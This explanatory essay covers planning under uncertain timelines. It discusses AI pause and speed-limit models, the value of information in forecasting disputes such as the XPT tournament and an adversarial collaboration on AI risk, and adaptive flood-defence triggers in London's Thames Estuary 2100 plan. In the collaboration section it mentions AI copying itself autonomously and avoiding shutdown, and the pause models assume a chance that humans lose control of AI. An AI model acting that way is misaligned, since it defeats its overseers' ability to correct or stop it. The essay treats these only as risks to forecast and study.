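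Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. Their regulator doesn't know exactly how an AI company learns or what it wants, but does know that the company may gain too much from success or bear too little of the harm. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the company may scale up by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The regulator can set the cap without guessing how the company learns, but still needs to know how quickly its own evidence will improve.

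### When does a pause pay?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when an AI company should stop improving its models and do safety research instead. Gan models the period between the Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, Gan assumes that this period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

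Safety research during a pause reduces the danger from every later model, but the current model remains dangerous in the meantime. The value of a short pause, per month, is

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Here *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the monthly hazard from the current model. (A total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to about 1.39.) At the start, *v* is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so the pause is worthwhile. By month 15.9, *v* has fallen to zero, because the current model is by then much more dangerous and less hazard remains for research to reduce.

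A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%. A later start is better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If safety research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately.

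Nobody has measured *m*. Gan sets it so that a year's pause with the usual amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He chose that drop to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project about a somewhat different policy. Because this value of *m* already assumes that a pause would work, the model can't be used as evidence that it would. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models. In one such case, limits on capability research stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

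Gan also considers a regulator who promises to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. The first promise requires safety research to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the company has at most 30 months. If research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule, because the research can't be finished before the deadline.

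Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will otherwise die within decades. A successful launch would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so delay has a heavy cost. The best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends on the risk of catastrophe at launch and on how fast safety work reduces it:

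| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the initial risk is 20% | Best delay if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 1 year |

The delays in the table are longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Two people who agree that the initial risk is 50% could therefore give different advice: one who expects the risk to fall by 1% a year could recommend launching at once, while one who expects it to fall by 10% a year could recommend waiting nine years.

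The best delay also depends on the discount rate. At 3%, it is 29 years instead of none for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year. Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify waiting longer.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once systems capable of AGI exist, because researchers can then study those systems directly. In many cases the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If researchers can also test the systems, the best launch date depends on the results. The people in charge launch soon if the systems keep passing and continue the safety work if they keep failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if those people are willing and able to act on the results.

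## What is it worth to find out which expert is right?

Tests, surveys and satellites cost money, so before paying for them a planner needs some idea of what their results would be worth. The *value of information* is how much the expected outcome improves when the planner learns something before acting. Robert Schlaifer, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard worked out the theory in the 1950s and 1960s.

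### Certainty and good guesses

If somebody could tell the planner the true date, the gain would be

value of perfect information = min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *t*)] − E[min over *a* of *L*(*a*, *t*)]

As before, *L*(*a*, *t*) is the loss from action *a* if the event comes in year *t*, and E is the average over dates, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected loss of the best action chosen without knowing the date. The second is the expected loss if the planner learns the date before choosing.

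In the invented example, with a 40% chance of an early event, the staged plan is best and has an expected loss of 33. A government that knew the date would build before an early event, losing 30, and wait before a late one, losing 15. Its expected loss would be 21, so knowing the date is worth 12.

According to the lecture notes *The value of information*, the value of perfect information equals the expected regret of the best action, which here is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12. No research on the date can therefore be worth more than 12 to this government.

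Real research gives only a clue. If *x* is a possible result of a study,

value of imperfect information = min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *t*)] − Σ *P*(*x*) × min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *t*) | *x*]

Suppose a study reports "early" or "late" and is right 80% of the time. An "early" report raises the chance of an early event from 40% to about 73%, so the government builds. A "late" report lowers that chance from 40% to about 14%, so the government waits. The study reduces the expected loss from 33 to 30.8, so it is worth only 2.2.

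| How often the study is right | Value with the staged plan available | Value if the government can only build or wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 16.1 |
| 100% | 12 | 21 |

A study that is right 70% of the time would raise the chance to about 61% or lower it to about 22%. The staged plan is still best either way, so the study is worth nothing. If the government could only build or wait, the same study would be worth 6.3, and knowing for certain which expert is right would be worth 21. A government with a flexible plan therefore has less need to settle the dispute, and one without such a plan should be willing to pay much more for research.

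The experts disagree about the date but nearly agree on what certainty is worth. It is worth 11 to the expert who gives an early event a 20% chance and 13 to the one who gives it 60%. The 80% study is worth 4.2 to the first expert and 5.2 to the second. Both values are higher than for a planner who pools their views, because each expert starts closer to a probability at which the best action changes.

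These figures assume that the government cares only about average losses. If it also dislikes risk, analysts can measure the value of information as a gain in expected utility or as the most the government should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the gain in expected utility when attitudes to risk matter.

### Choosing what to study

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend too much effort on timelines. They believe the danger already justifies a pause, whatever the date, so a better forecast would not change what they ask for. Others reply that many officials do not yet think AI is urgent, and that forecasts with some empirical basis have already drawn governments' attention. Both can be right, because the value of a forecast depends on whose decision it might change.

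A planner choosing what to study should look for a question whose answer would move the experts, preferably one they expect to be answered differently. An expert who revises her beliefs consistently must expect, on average, to end up where she started. Suppose both experts think two results are equally likely, and the first would move them both to 40%. Then the second must move the 60% expert to 80% and the 20% expert to 0%. The gap between them would be 0 points after the first result and 80 after the second, so the average would still be 40. In general, two experts who give the same probability to each answer can't expect the answer to bring them closer.

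The answer also has to change the action. In the invented example, that means moving the planner's probability above 62.5% or below about 15%.

### A persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to test whether forecasters could persuade one another. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts refined their forecasts and written arguments in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good arguments.

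*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecasts of when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could account for much of that rise.

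Some of the disagreement may have come from how the questions were worded. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Before paying for research to settle a dispute, a planner could cheaply ask the same people the same question in two ways.

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could compare some of the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI:

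| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

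The ratio measures how strongly a result favours one group's view over the other's. In the invented example, a result has to be 2.5 times as probable on the early expert's view as on the other's to raise the planner's probability from 40% to 62.5%. If the two experts had differed as much as these groups did, either the MMLU score or the Olympiad result would have been enough for the government to build now.

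Experts may also have done better on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. Domain experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The tournament also showed no link between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk, so the AI results are weaker evidence about distant dates than the ratios suggest.

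### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive method called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the spring of 2023, 11 "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts spent eight weeks on one (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

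The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even that small change was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

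Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people discuss much more often, were not strong cruxes.

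Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were. A concerned participant who starts at 25% might think a question has a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to about 6%, but a "no" would raise it only to about 30%. So even a good question will most likely produce the answer that barely changes her estimate.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups were fairly close on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group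 put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly.

A question that scores well as a crux may still be worthless to a planner, because the score measures how much the answer would change beliefs, not whether it would change what anyone does. One participant argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. For a government that agrees, research that could only move its estimate between those figures has no value. A government considering a very expensive pause might respond differently to the two figures, so the same research could be worth a great deal to it.

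*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the project, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. The project's organisers acknowledge that even then it will be unclear how far to trust the group that was right about 2030 on what will happen by 2100.

### Do short-run results tell the experts apart?

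LEAP's spring 2026 survey helps test how much a planner can learn from a benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and Mythos reached 3.1 hours in May, so most of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened.

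That was fast, but it does little to show which group is right, because the groups' forecasts were only half an hour apart. They disagreed much more about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. That question is a better test because an early result would surprise the public far more than the superforecasters.

The eight-hour question also tests an odd slowdown implied by the experts' answers. Their medians imply that the time horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take at least three more years to grow by a further factor of 2.4. If the time horizon kept doubling every few months, the experts would have reason to doubt whatever made them expect a slowdown.

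Even so, the answer to the eight-hour question may be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, but the two groups' median dates for AGI, 2047 and 2050, were only three years apart. Both groups must therefore expect most of the delay to come after AI can do a day's programming. Evidence about that later period would be more useful to a planner. For the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil, this means measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, as METR tried to do at Anthropic in November, because they disagree about whether each speedup will lead to further speedups.

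### The value of a better satellite

Climate scientists have put a price on settling a dispute sooner. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, studied CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the rate of global warming more accurately than existing instruments. The variance of an estimated trend is

σ² = 12 × (*N* + *C* + *O*) / *T*³

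where *T* is the number of years of observation, and *N*, *C* and *O* are the contributions of natural variability, drifting calibration and gaps in the satellite's coverage. Doubling the length of the record reduces the variance by a factor of eight. Better instruments reduce *C* and *O*, so scientists can reach the same confidence with a shorter record.

In the model, emissions continue as usual until the satellites show, with 95% confidence, that warming exceeds 0.2°C per decade. Governments then choose the best of four emission paths. CLARREO's value comes from letting them make that choice earlier. That value is $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5%, $9 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%, all in 2008 dollars.

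Learning earlier can do harm if the planner is committed to a bad response. At a 5% discount rate, the most drastic emission cuts in the model cost more than the damage they prevent. If governments had bound themselves to make those cuts as soon as the alarm sounded, an earlier alarm would cost them about $1.2 trillion. The formula for imperfect information rules out this kind of loss because it assumes that the planner chooses the best action after each result.

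The estimate of trillions assumes that the world does nothing until the alarm and then responds immediately and well. If the world had already begun cutting emissions, it would probably gain less, just as the invented government gains less from research if it has the staged plan. It would gain nothing if it ignored the alarm.

Estimates like this one also have to assume how fast scientists will learn. *The Economic Value of Climate Information in Adaptation Decisions* (Dawson, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) instead used a real case, comparing official British sea-level projections published in 2002 and 2009. It applied both sets to the coastal railway at Dawlish in Devon, which storms closed for two months in 2014. The railway's owner could strengthen the sea defences for £528 million or build an inland route for about £2.2 billion. The newer projections added local detail, such as the movement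 of the land, but raised the expected sea level in 2050 by less than 4 cm.

### When evidence misleads

The value of a study also depends on the planner knowing how reliable it is. If the invented government believes a study is right 80% of the time, it will build after an "early" report and wait after a "late" one. If the study is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss from following it is 35.7, compared with 33 for ignoring it and keeping to the staged plan. Trusting the study too much therefore raises the expected loss by 2.7, which is more than the 2.2 by which a study that really was right 80% of the time would have lowered it.

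A whole field can make this kind of mistake for years. Climate researchers call it *negative learning* when new technical information moves scientists away from the answer that later proves right. In the early 1980s, models of the ozone layer began to predict less damage. By 1984 they projected that emissions at the 1980 level would eventually destroy only 2 to 4% of the ozone, which supported many governments' decision to wait and learn more. But the models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles. Scientists then discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which those reactions help explain.

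A simulation with the DICE climate model shows how careful updating can make forecasts worse. An unknown feedback adds to the warming once temperatures have risen by 1°C. Scientists whose model lacks this feedback attribute the extra warming to a higher climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and grow more confident in an estimate that is too high. Their forecasts of future warming are still too low, because the feedback grows differently from the effect they are adjusting. Although their forecasts for the year 2150 improve as that year approaches, their forecasts for a hundred years ahead get worse with each round of new data. The world cuts emissions too little, at an average cost of $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars.

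AI forecasters could make a similar mistake if their model has no software feedback loop. They could respond to each surprising year by assuming a faster steady rate of progress, and the model would fit past data well but fail to predict the acceleration if the loop began. The opposite mistake is to treat a temporary surge as lasting, as American demographers did when they projected the baby boom's high birth rates forward. A planner can partly guard against both mistakes by updating two models, one with the loop and one without, and scoring each on its forecasts a fixed number of years ahead.

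## How can flood defences follow the sea instead of a forecast?

Planners who can't agree on a date can sometimes plan to replace a flood wall when the sea reaches a certain level, whether that happens in 2060 or 2120. Coastal engineers can calculate the level at which a wall or barrier no longer gives enough protection, and tide gauges show how close the water is to it. Planners still need forecasts, because a large barrier takes decades to build, but only for as far ahead as the work takes.

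### When will the sea be a metre higher?

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected that the average sea level would likely rise by 0.28 to 0.55 metres by 2100 with very low greenhouse gas emissions, and by 0.63 to 1.01 metres with very high ones. It could not rule out a rise of almost 2 metres with very high emissions, because scientists don't understand some of the ways an ice sheet might collapse well enough to estimate their probability.

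Individual specialists disagree more widely. Benjamin Horton and colleagues published a survey of 106 specialists in 2020. Its central two-thirds range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.63 to 1.32 metres with high emissions. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues pooled the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists and estimated a more than 5% chance that seas will rise over 2 metres by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C.

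Forecasts of sea level rise that differ by 0.7 metres in 2100 differ by decades in when the rise reaches one metre. If, by the end of the century, the sea is rising by 10 mm a year at the low end of Horton's range and 20 mm a year at the high end, the total rise reaches one metre in about 2137 at the low end and about 2084 at the high end. Those dates are half a century apart, although both assume the same emissions.

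The gap is wider when other emissions scenarios and other places are included. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study led by the Met Office (Britain's weather service) and the University of Bristol. It projects that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. If the sea rose steadily between those years, the rise would pass one metre between about 2170 and 2250. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", unstable ice sheets raise the sea by more than 15 metres by 2300.

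For London, the government's Environment Agency plans for a much earlier date. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's ten-year review of the capital's flood plan, uses the highest official scenario, in which the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The rise would reach one metre around 2090. The agency uses this scenario because so many people and valuable buildings are at risk.

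Extreme water levels are certain to rise during this century and beyond, according to *Climate change impacts on coastal flooding* (2025), a British and Irish science review. Engineers therefore know they will have to raise flood defences, but they don't know when.

### Levels first, dates afterwards

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to plan for this kind of uncertainty. For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting its objective, called its *adaptation tipping point*. Scenario discovery can help to find this point when several factors matter at once. Planners then ask which measures could take over there, and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations for changing from one measure to another. They choose first steps that leave many routes open, and decide what to monitor so that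 they know when to switch measures.

Suppose a town's sea wall can cope with another 0.3 metres of sea-level rise, a raised wall with 0.8 metres and a tidal barrier with 2 metres.

| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | Lasts, at 5 mm a year | Lasts, at 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wall | 0.3 m | 60 years | 30 years |
| Raised wall | 0.8 m | 160 years | 80 years |
| Tidal barrier | 2.0 m | 400 years | 200 years |

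Two engineers who disagree about how fast the sea will rise will disagree about every date in this table, but they can agree on the heights and the order of the work. They can also agree to give the raised wall foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later.

The heights depend on how much risk the town will accept. A wall that has to keep out a flood with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year will need raising sooner than one that only has to keep out a 1-in-100 flood. How much risk to accept is a question of priorities, which a council can settle with a vote, unlike the question of how the Antarctic ice sheet will behave.

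### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan covers an area with 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London, closes when forecasters expect a storm tide or another unusually high tide. The walls upstream therefore only have to hold back normal high tides, while those downstream must also hold back storm tides.

The Environment Agency began work on the plan in 2002, using government guidance that implied a rise of about 90 cm by 2100. Planners added an extreme scenario of 4.2 metres after a climate conference in 2005, according to *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London*, a case study from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The final plan assumed 90 cm, but it can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's five-year review.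 Nobody has to build for 2.7 metres now. The extreme scenario shows whether the early works would get in the way of the later ones if the sea rose that far.

The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) rejected a single huge investment at the start because it would have been expensive and bad for the environment, and could have been wasted if the sea rose more slowly than expected. The plan also ruled out several structures, including a permanent dam, which would have harmed water quality and drainage, and a narrower river mouth, which would not have lowered flood levels.

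Four types of scheme remained. The agency could improve the existing defences, let storm water into four marshes to lower the peak, build a new barrier further downstream, or build a barrier with locks so that ships could pass while the gates were shut. The two favourites in 2012 were improving the existing defences and building a new barrier at Long Reach, near Dartford. Officials expected the main works late in the century to cost £6 billion to £7 billion. The two schemes' schedules were identical until 2070, so nobody had to choose between them in 2012. People who expected a fast rise and people who expected a slow one could support the same work for decades.

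*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, lists the conditions behind the main deadlines. Heights in the table are above Ordnance Datum, the zero level for heights in Britain. The "1-in-1,000 level" is the height that the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year.

| Measure | The agency must finish before | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
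| Raise downstream walls by 0.3 to 0.6 m | The 1-in-1,000 level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m | The barrier closes more than 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1 to 1.5 m | The 1-in-1,000 level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | Closures again pass 50 a year | 2100 | 2090 |

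The limit is 50 closures because engineers need time between them to maintain the gates, and because closing the barrier more often raises the risk that it will fail when London needs it. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the gates open during higher tides, so the barrier closes less often.

### Why the dates moved

The agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. Some are physical, such as sea level, storm tides and river flows. Others cover the condition of the walls, the number of barrier closures, new building on the flood plain and public attitudes to risk. If any indicator changes quickly, the agency can review the plan sooner.

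In the first ten years, the sea rose much as the original plan assumed. At Southend, the average rise had been about 1.4 mm a year since 1911 and 3.6 mm a year since 1990. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) gives this agreement with the plan as a reason to keep the 2070 date for the barrier. But the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward by 15 years, mainly because it had adopted a higher projection of future sea-level rise and raised its estimate of present spring tides. It also lowered its estimate of present storm tides, and that change alone might have allowed a later date for the downstream walls.

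The plan therefore still depends partly on forecasts. The agency has to finish each job before the water reaches the limit, so it must project when that will happen, and the deadlines change when the projections do. The required heights stay the same, so an engineer designing a wall today can rely on its height even if the deadline later moves by 15 years.

Estimates of lead time changed as well. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moves the choice of barrier scheme from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream wall-raising, instead of five. A ten-year error in estimating planning time shifts a decision as much as the same error in an ice-sheet forecast, and it should be easier to avoid.

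Choosing a scheme has become harder because the options turned out to differ less in costs and benefits than they had seemed to in 2012. The Environment Agency therefore stopped favouring two of them and kept every option open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven, four of which have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. Whichever it picks, the agency expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120.

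In August 2026 the 2070 date also came into question. The Greenwich Wire (2026), following a Financial Times report, said senior officials had told ministers that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060 because the gates are closing more often than expected. Construction could take as long as 30 years and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes 30 years, the government would have to choose a scheme between 2020 and 2030 to meet those dates. A choice in 2040 would produce a barrier in 2070, 10 to 20 years late.

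A lead time of thirty years is plausible. The present barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it, although construction took only the last ten. The agency has said it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the agency is also preparing a timetable that could bring the decision forward from 2040.

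The same officials expect the barrier to be closing 50 times a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls that are supposed to keep closures below that number.

### Where should the trigger be?

A trigger has to start the work while there is still time to finish it. If the sea rises at a steady rate, the trigger must be at least this far below the limit:

distance below the limit = rate of rise × (years to detect the change + lead time)

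Suppose a barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, and engineers need 10 years of measurements to be sure the sea has reached the trigger. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, the trigger has to be 5 × 40 = 200 mm below the limit, and if it rises 10 mm a year, the trigger has to be 400 mm below.

| Trigger | If the sea rises 5 mm a year | If the sea rises 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mm below the limit | Barrier ready just in time | Barrier 20 years late |
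| 400 mm below the limit | Barrier 40 years early | Barrier ready just in time |

The trigger therefore still depends on a forecast, because the engineers need to know roughly how fast the sea will rise over the next 40 years, though they no longer need to know when it will be a metre higher. At a discount rate of 3%, paying for a £20 billion barrier 40 years too early wastes about £14 billion in present value. Finishing it 20 years too late instead leaves the city below its chosen standard of protection for two decades, though a flood may not happen in that time.

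An accelerating sea is harder to plan for. If the rate is now *r* and grows by *a* each year, the sea rises over the next *T* years by

*rT* + ½*aT*²

With a present rate of 5 mm a year that grows by 0.1 mm each year, it rises by 280 mm in 40 years. A trigger 200 mm below the limit would then give only about 31 years' notice, and the barrier would be nine years late. (A trigger based on AI capabilities has the same problem, and AI progress may speed up far more sharply than the sea.)

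Measurements from Southend don't yet show how much acceleration to allow for. At the recent rate of 3.6 mm a year, the sea would rise by 144 mm in 40 years. But to rise by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, as in the agency's highest scenario, it would have to average nearly 13 mm a year from 2018 onwards, or about 510 mm in 40 years. The agency still found the recent rate comparable to that scenario, in which most of the rise comes later, so the measurements so far are consistent with either a steady rise or the highest scenario.

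A shorter lead time makes the forecast matter less. If the government buys the land, completes the design and obtains permission beforehand, as in the staged plan, only 10 years of construction remain. The trigger then needs to be 100 mm below the limit at the slower rate and 200 mm below it at the faster one. An engineer who wrongly assumes the slower rate is 10 years late instead of 20.

Some defences need hardly any warning. The Dutch protect much of their coast by adding sand to beaches and the nearby seabed, and they can add more each year if the sea rises faster. Large structures can't be adjusted as quickly. After the flood of 1953, which also devastated the Netherlands, the Dutch took about half a century to complete their new dikes, dams and storm barriers, as ClimateChangePost notes.

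### A fast rise or a bad decade?

Detection takes years because winds, tides and air pressure move the sea up and down around its trend. Suppose that the yearly average at a tide gauge varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 30 mm, independently from year to year. After *T* years, the standard error of the measured trend, in millimetres a year, is about

30 × √12 / *T*^1.5

The same relationship applied to the satellite record of warming. To tell whether the sea is rising by 5 or 10 mm a year, engineers might raise the alarm whenever the measured rate is above 7.5 mm a year.

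| Length of record | Standard error | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 5 mm | Chance of missing a true rate of 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.3 mm a year | 22% | 22% |
| 15 years | 1.8 mm a year | 8% | 8% |
| 20 years | 1.2 mm a year | 2% | 2% |

A ten-year record may therefore be too short. If the engineers wait 20 years to be surer, the trigger for a 30-year project has to be 500 mm below the limit to allow for the faster rate, and they will often have to act on a rise that has barely begun. They could instead keep the ten-year record and lower the alarm threshold to 6 mm a year. They would miss a fast rise only 11% of the time, but raise a false alarm 38% of the time.

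The public notices floods more than trends, so some planners count floods. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise*, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) count how often water reaches a given height within a monitoring period. They distinguish a *signal*, which gives early warning, from a *trigger*, at which planners must decide to change course. For each choice of height and number of times, they calculate the chances of acting too early and too late.

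Suppose a coastal road floods once a decade on average, and the council will act if it floods three times in a decade. Even if nothing has changed, there is an 8% chance of three or more floods by bad luck. If floods have become three times as common, there is still a 42% chance of fewer than three, in which case the council does nothing for another decade. If it acts after two floods instead, the chance of missing the change falls to 20%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 26%.

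Stephens and colleagues conclude that planners can be confident of acting before a harmful threshold is reached, but will find it hard to avoid sometimes acting too early. Planners can limit the cost of false alarms by responding to early warnings with inexpensive steps. Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021), a New Zealand guide, has planners review at the early-warning signal whether they are still meeting their objectives, and start the next measure only at the trigger.

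A trigger based on a single year of Thames Barrier closures would have raised a false alarm in 2014. The barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, exactly the planned limit, although it had closed more than ten times in only two earlier years. It did not come close to 50 again in the next six years, and by 2020 closures still showed no statistically significant upward trend. The agency uses an average, which avoids that mistake but will respond more slowly when closures really do increase.

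The number of closures also depends on how the agency runs the barrier. It sometimes closes the gates to reduce river flooding in west London, a practice it plans to end by 2035. It also closes them at times as a precaution, because tide forecasts are imprecise. Better forecasts and different rules could therefore lower the count even as the sea kept rising. These changes may be sensible, but a government could also use them to stay under the limit and postpone an expensive decision.

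### Land, money and delay

An adaptive plan is better than a fixed one only if the later options are still available when they are needed. London will probably need a site for a new barrier, and the agency has marked two areas to search, 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend. The agency also needs the right to use land for flood storage. Until it chooses between the possible schemes, it has to secure land for all of them, in a part of England where land is in great demand.

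Keeping land free preserves the option of using it for flood defences, and a planner can compare the cost of doing so with the benefit. Suppose a site is worth £500 million and could earn 3% a year if used for something else. Holding it empty from the end of 2026 until 2040 would cost about £210 million, ignoring discounting. If losing the site would add £2 billion to the cost of protecting London, it is worth holding if the chance of needing it is above about 10%. Keeping every option open would therefore waste money on any site that London was very unlikely to need.

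Early defences can also make later choices harder. Keeler, McNamara and Irish (2018), in *Responding to sea level rise*, argue that protection encourages investment in coastal property, which then creates demand for more protection. In the area the Thames plan covers, the number of homes rose by 17% between 2009 and the ten-year review, and their total value by 61%. Much of this would probably have happened anyway, given London's housing market. Whatever the cause, each new street makes it more expensive to give up land to the river. Along the river in Charlton, next to the barrier, the agency has warned against ground-floor homes, and the council now proposes taller buildings there.

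Keeler and colleagues also think that existing planning procedures are biased towards delay. The law may not suit adaptive plans either. *National guidance for adapting to coastal hazards and sea-level rise* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2018) points out that planning rules aim for certainty, with fixed maps and fixed periods, while the sea keeps changing. A trigger that a council adopts only as guidance may have little force against a landowner with permission to build.

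Money is a more immediate obstacle in London. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, including a replacement for the barrier. This is about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, because of inflation, walls deteriorating faster than expected and a better understanding of the defences. Officials' latest estimate for a new barrier alone is higher than that total. The main government grant will not cover all the work, so the agency has to find contributions from businesses, landowners and others who benefit. Even if a trigger works as intended, the money to act on it may not be available.

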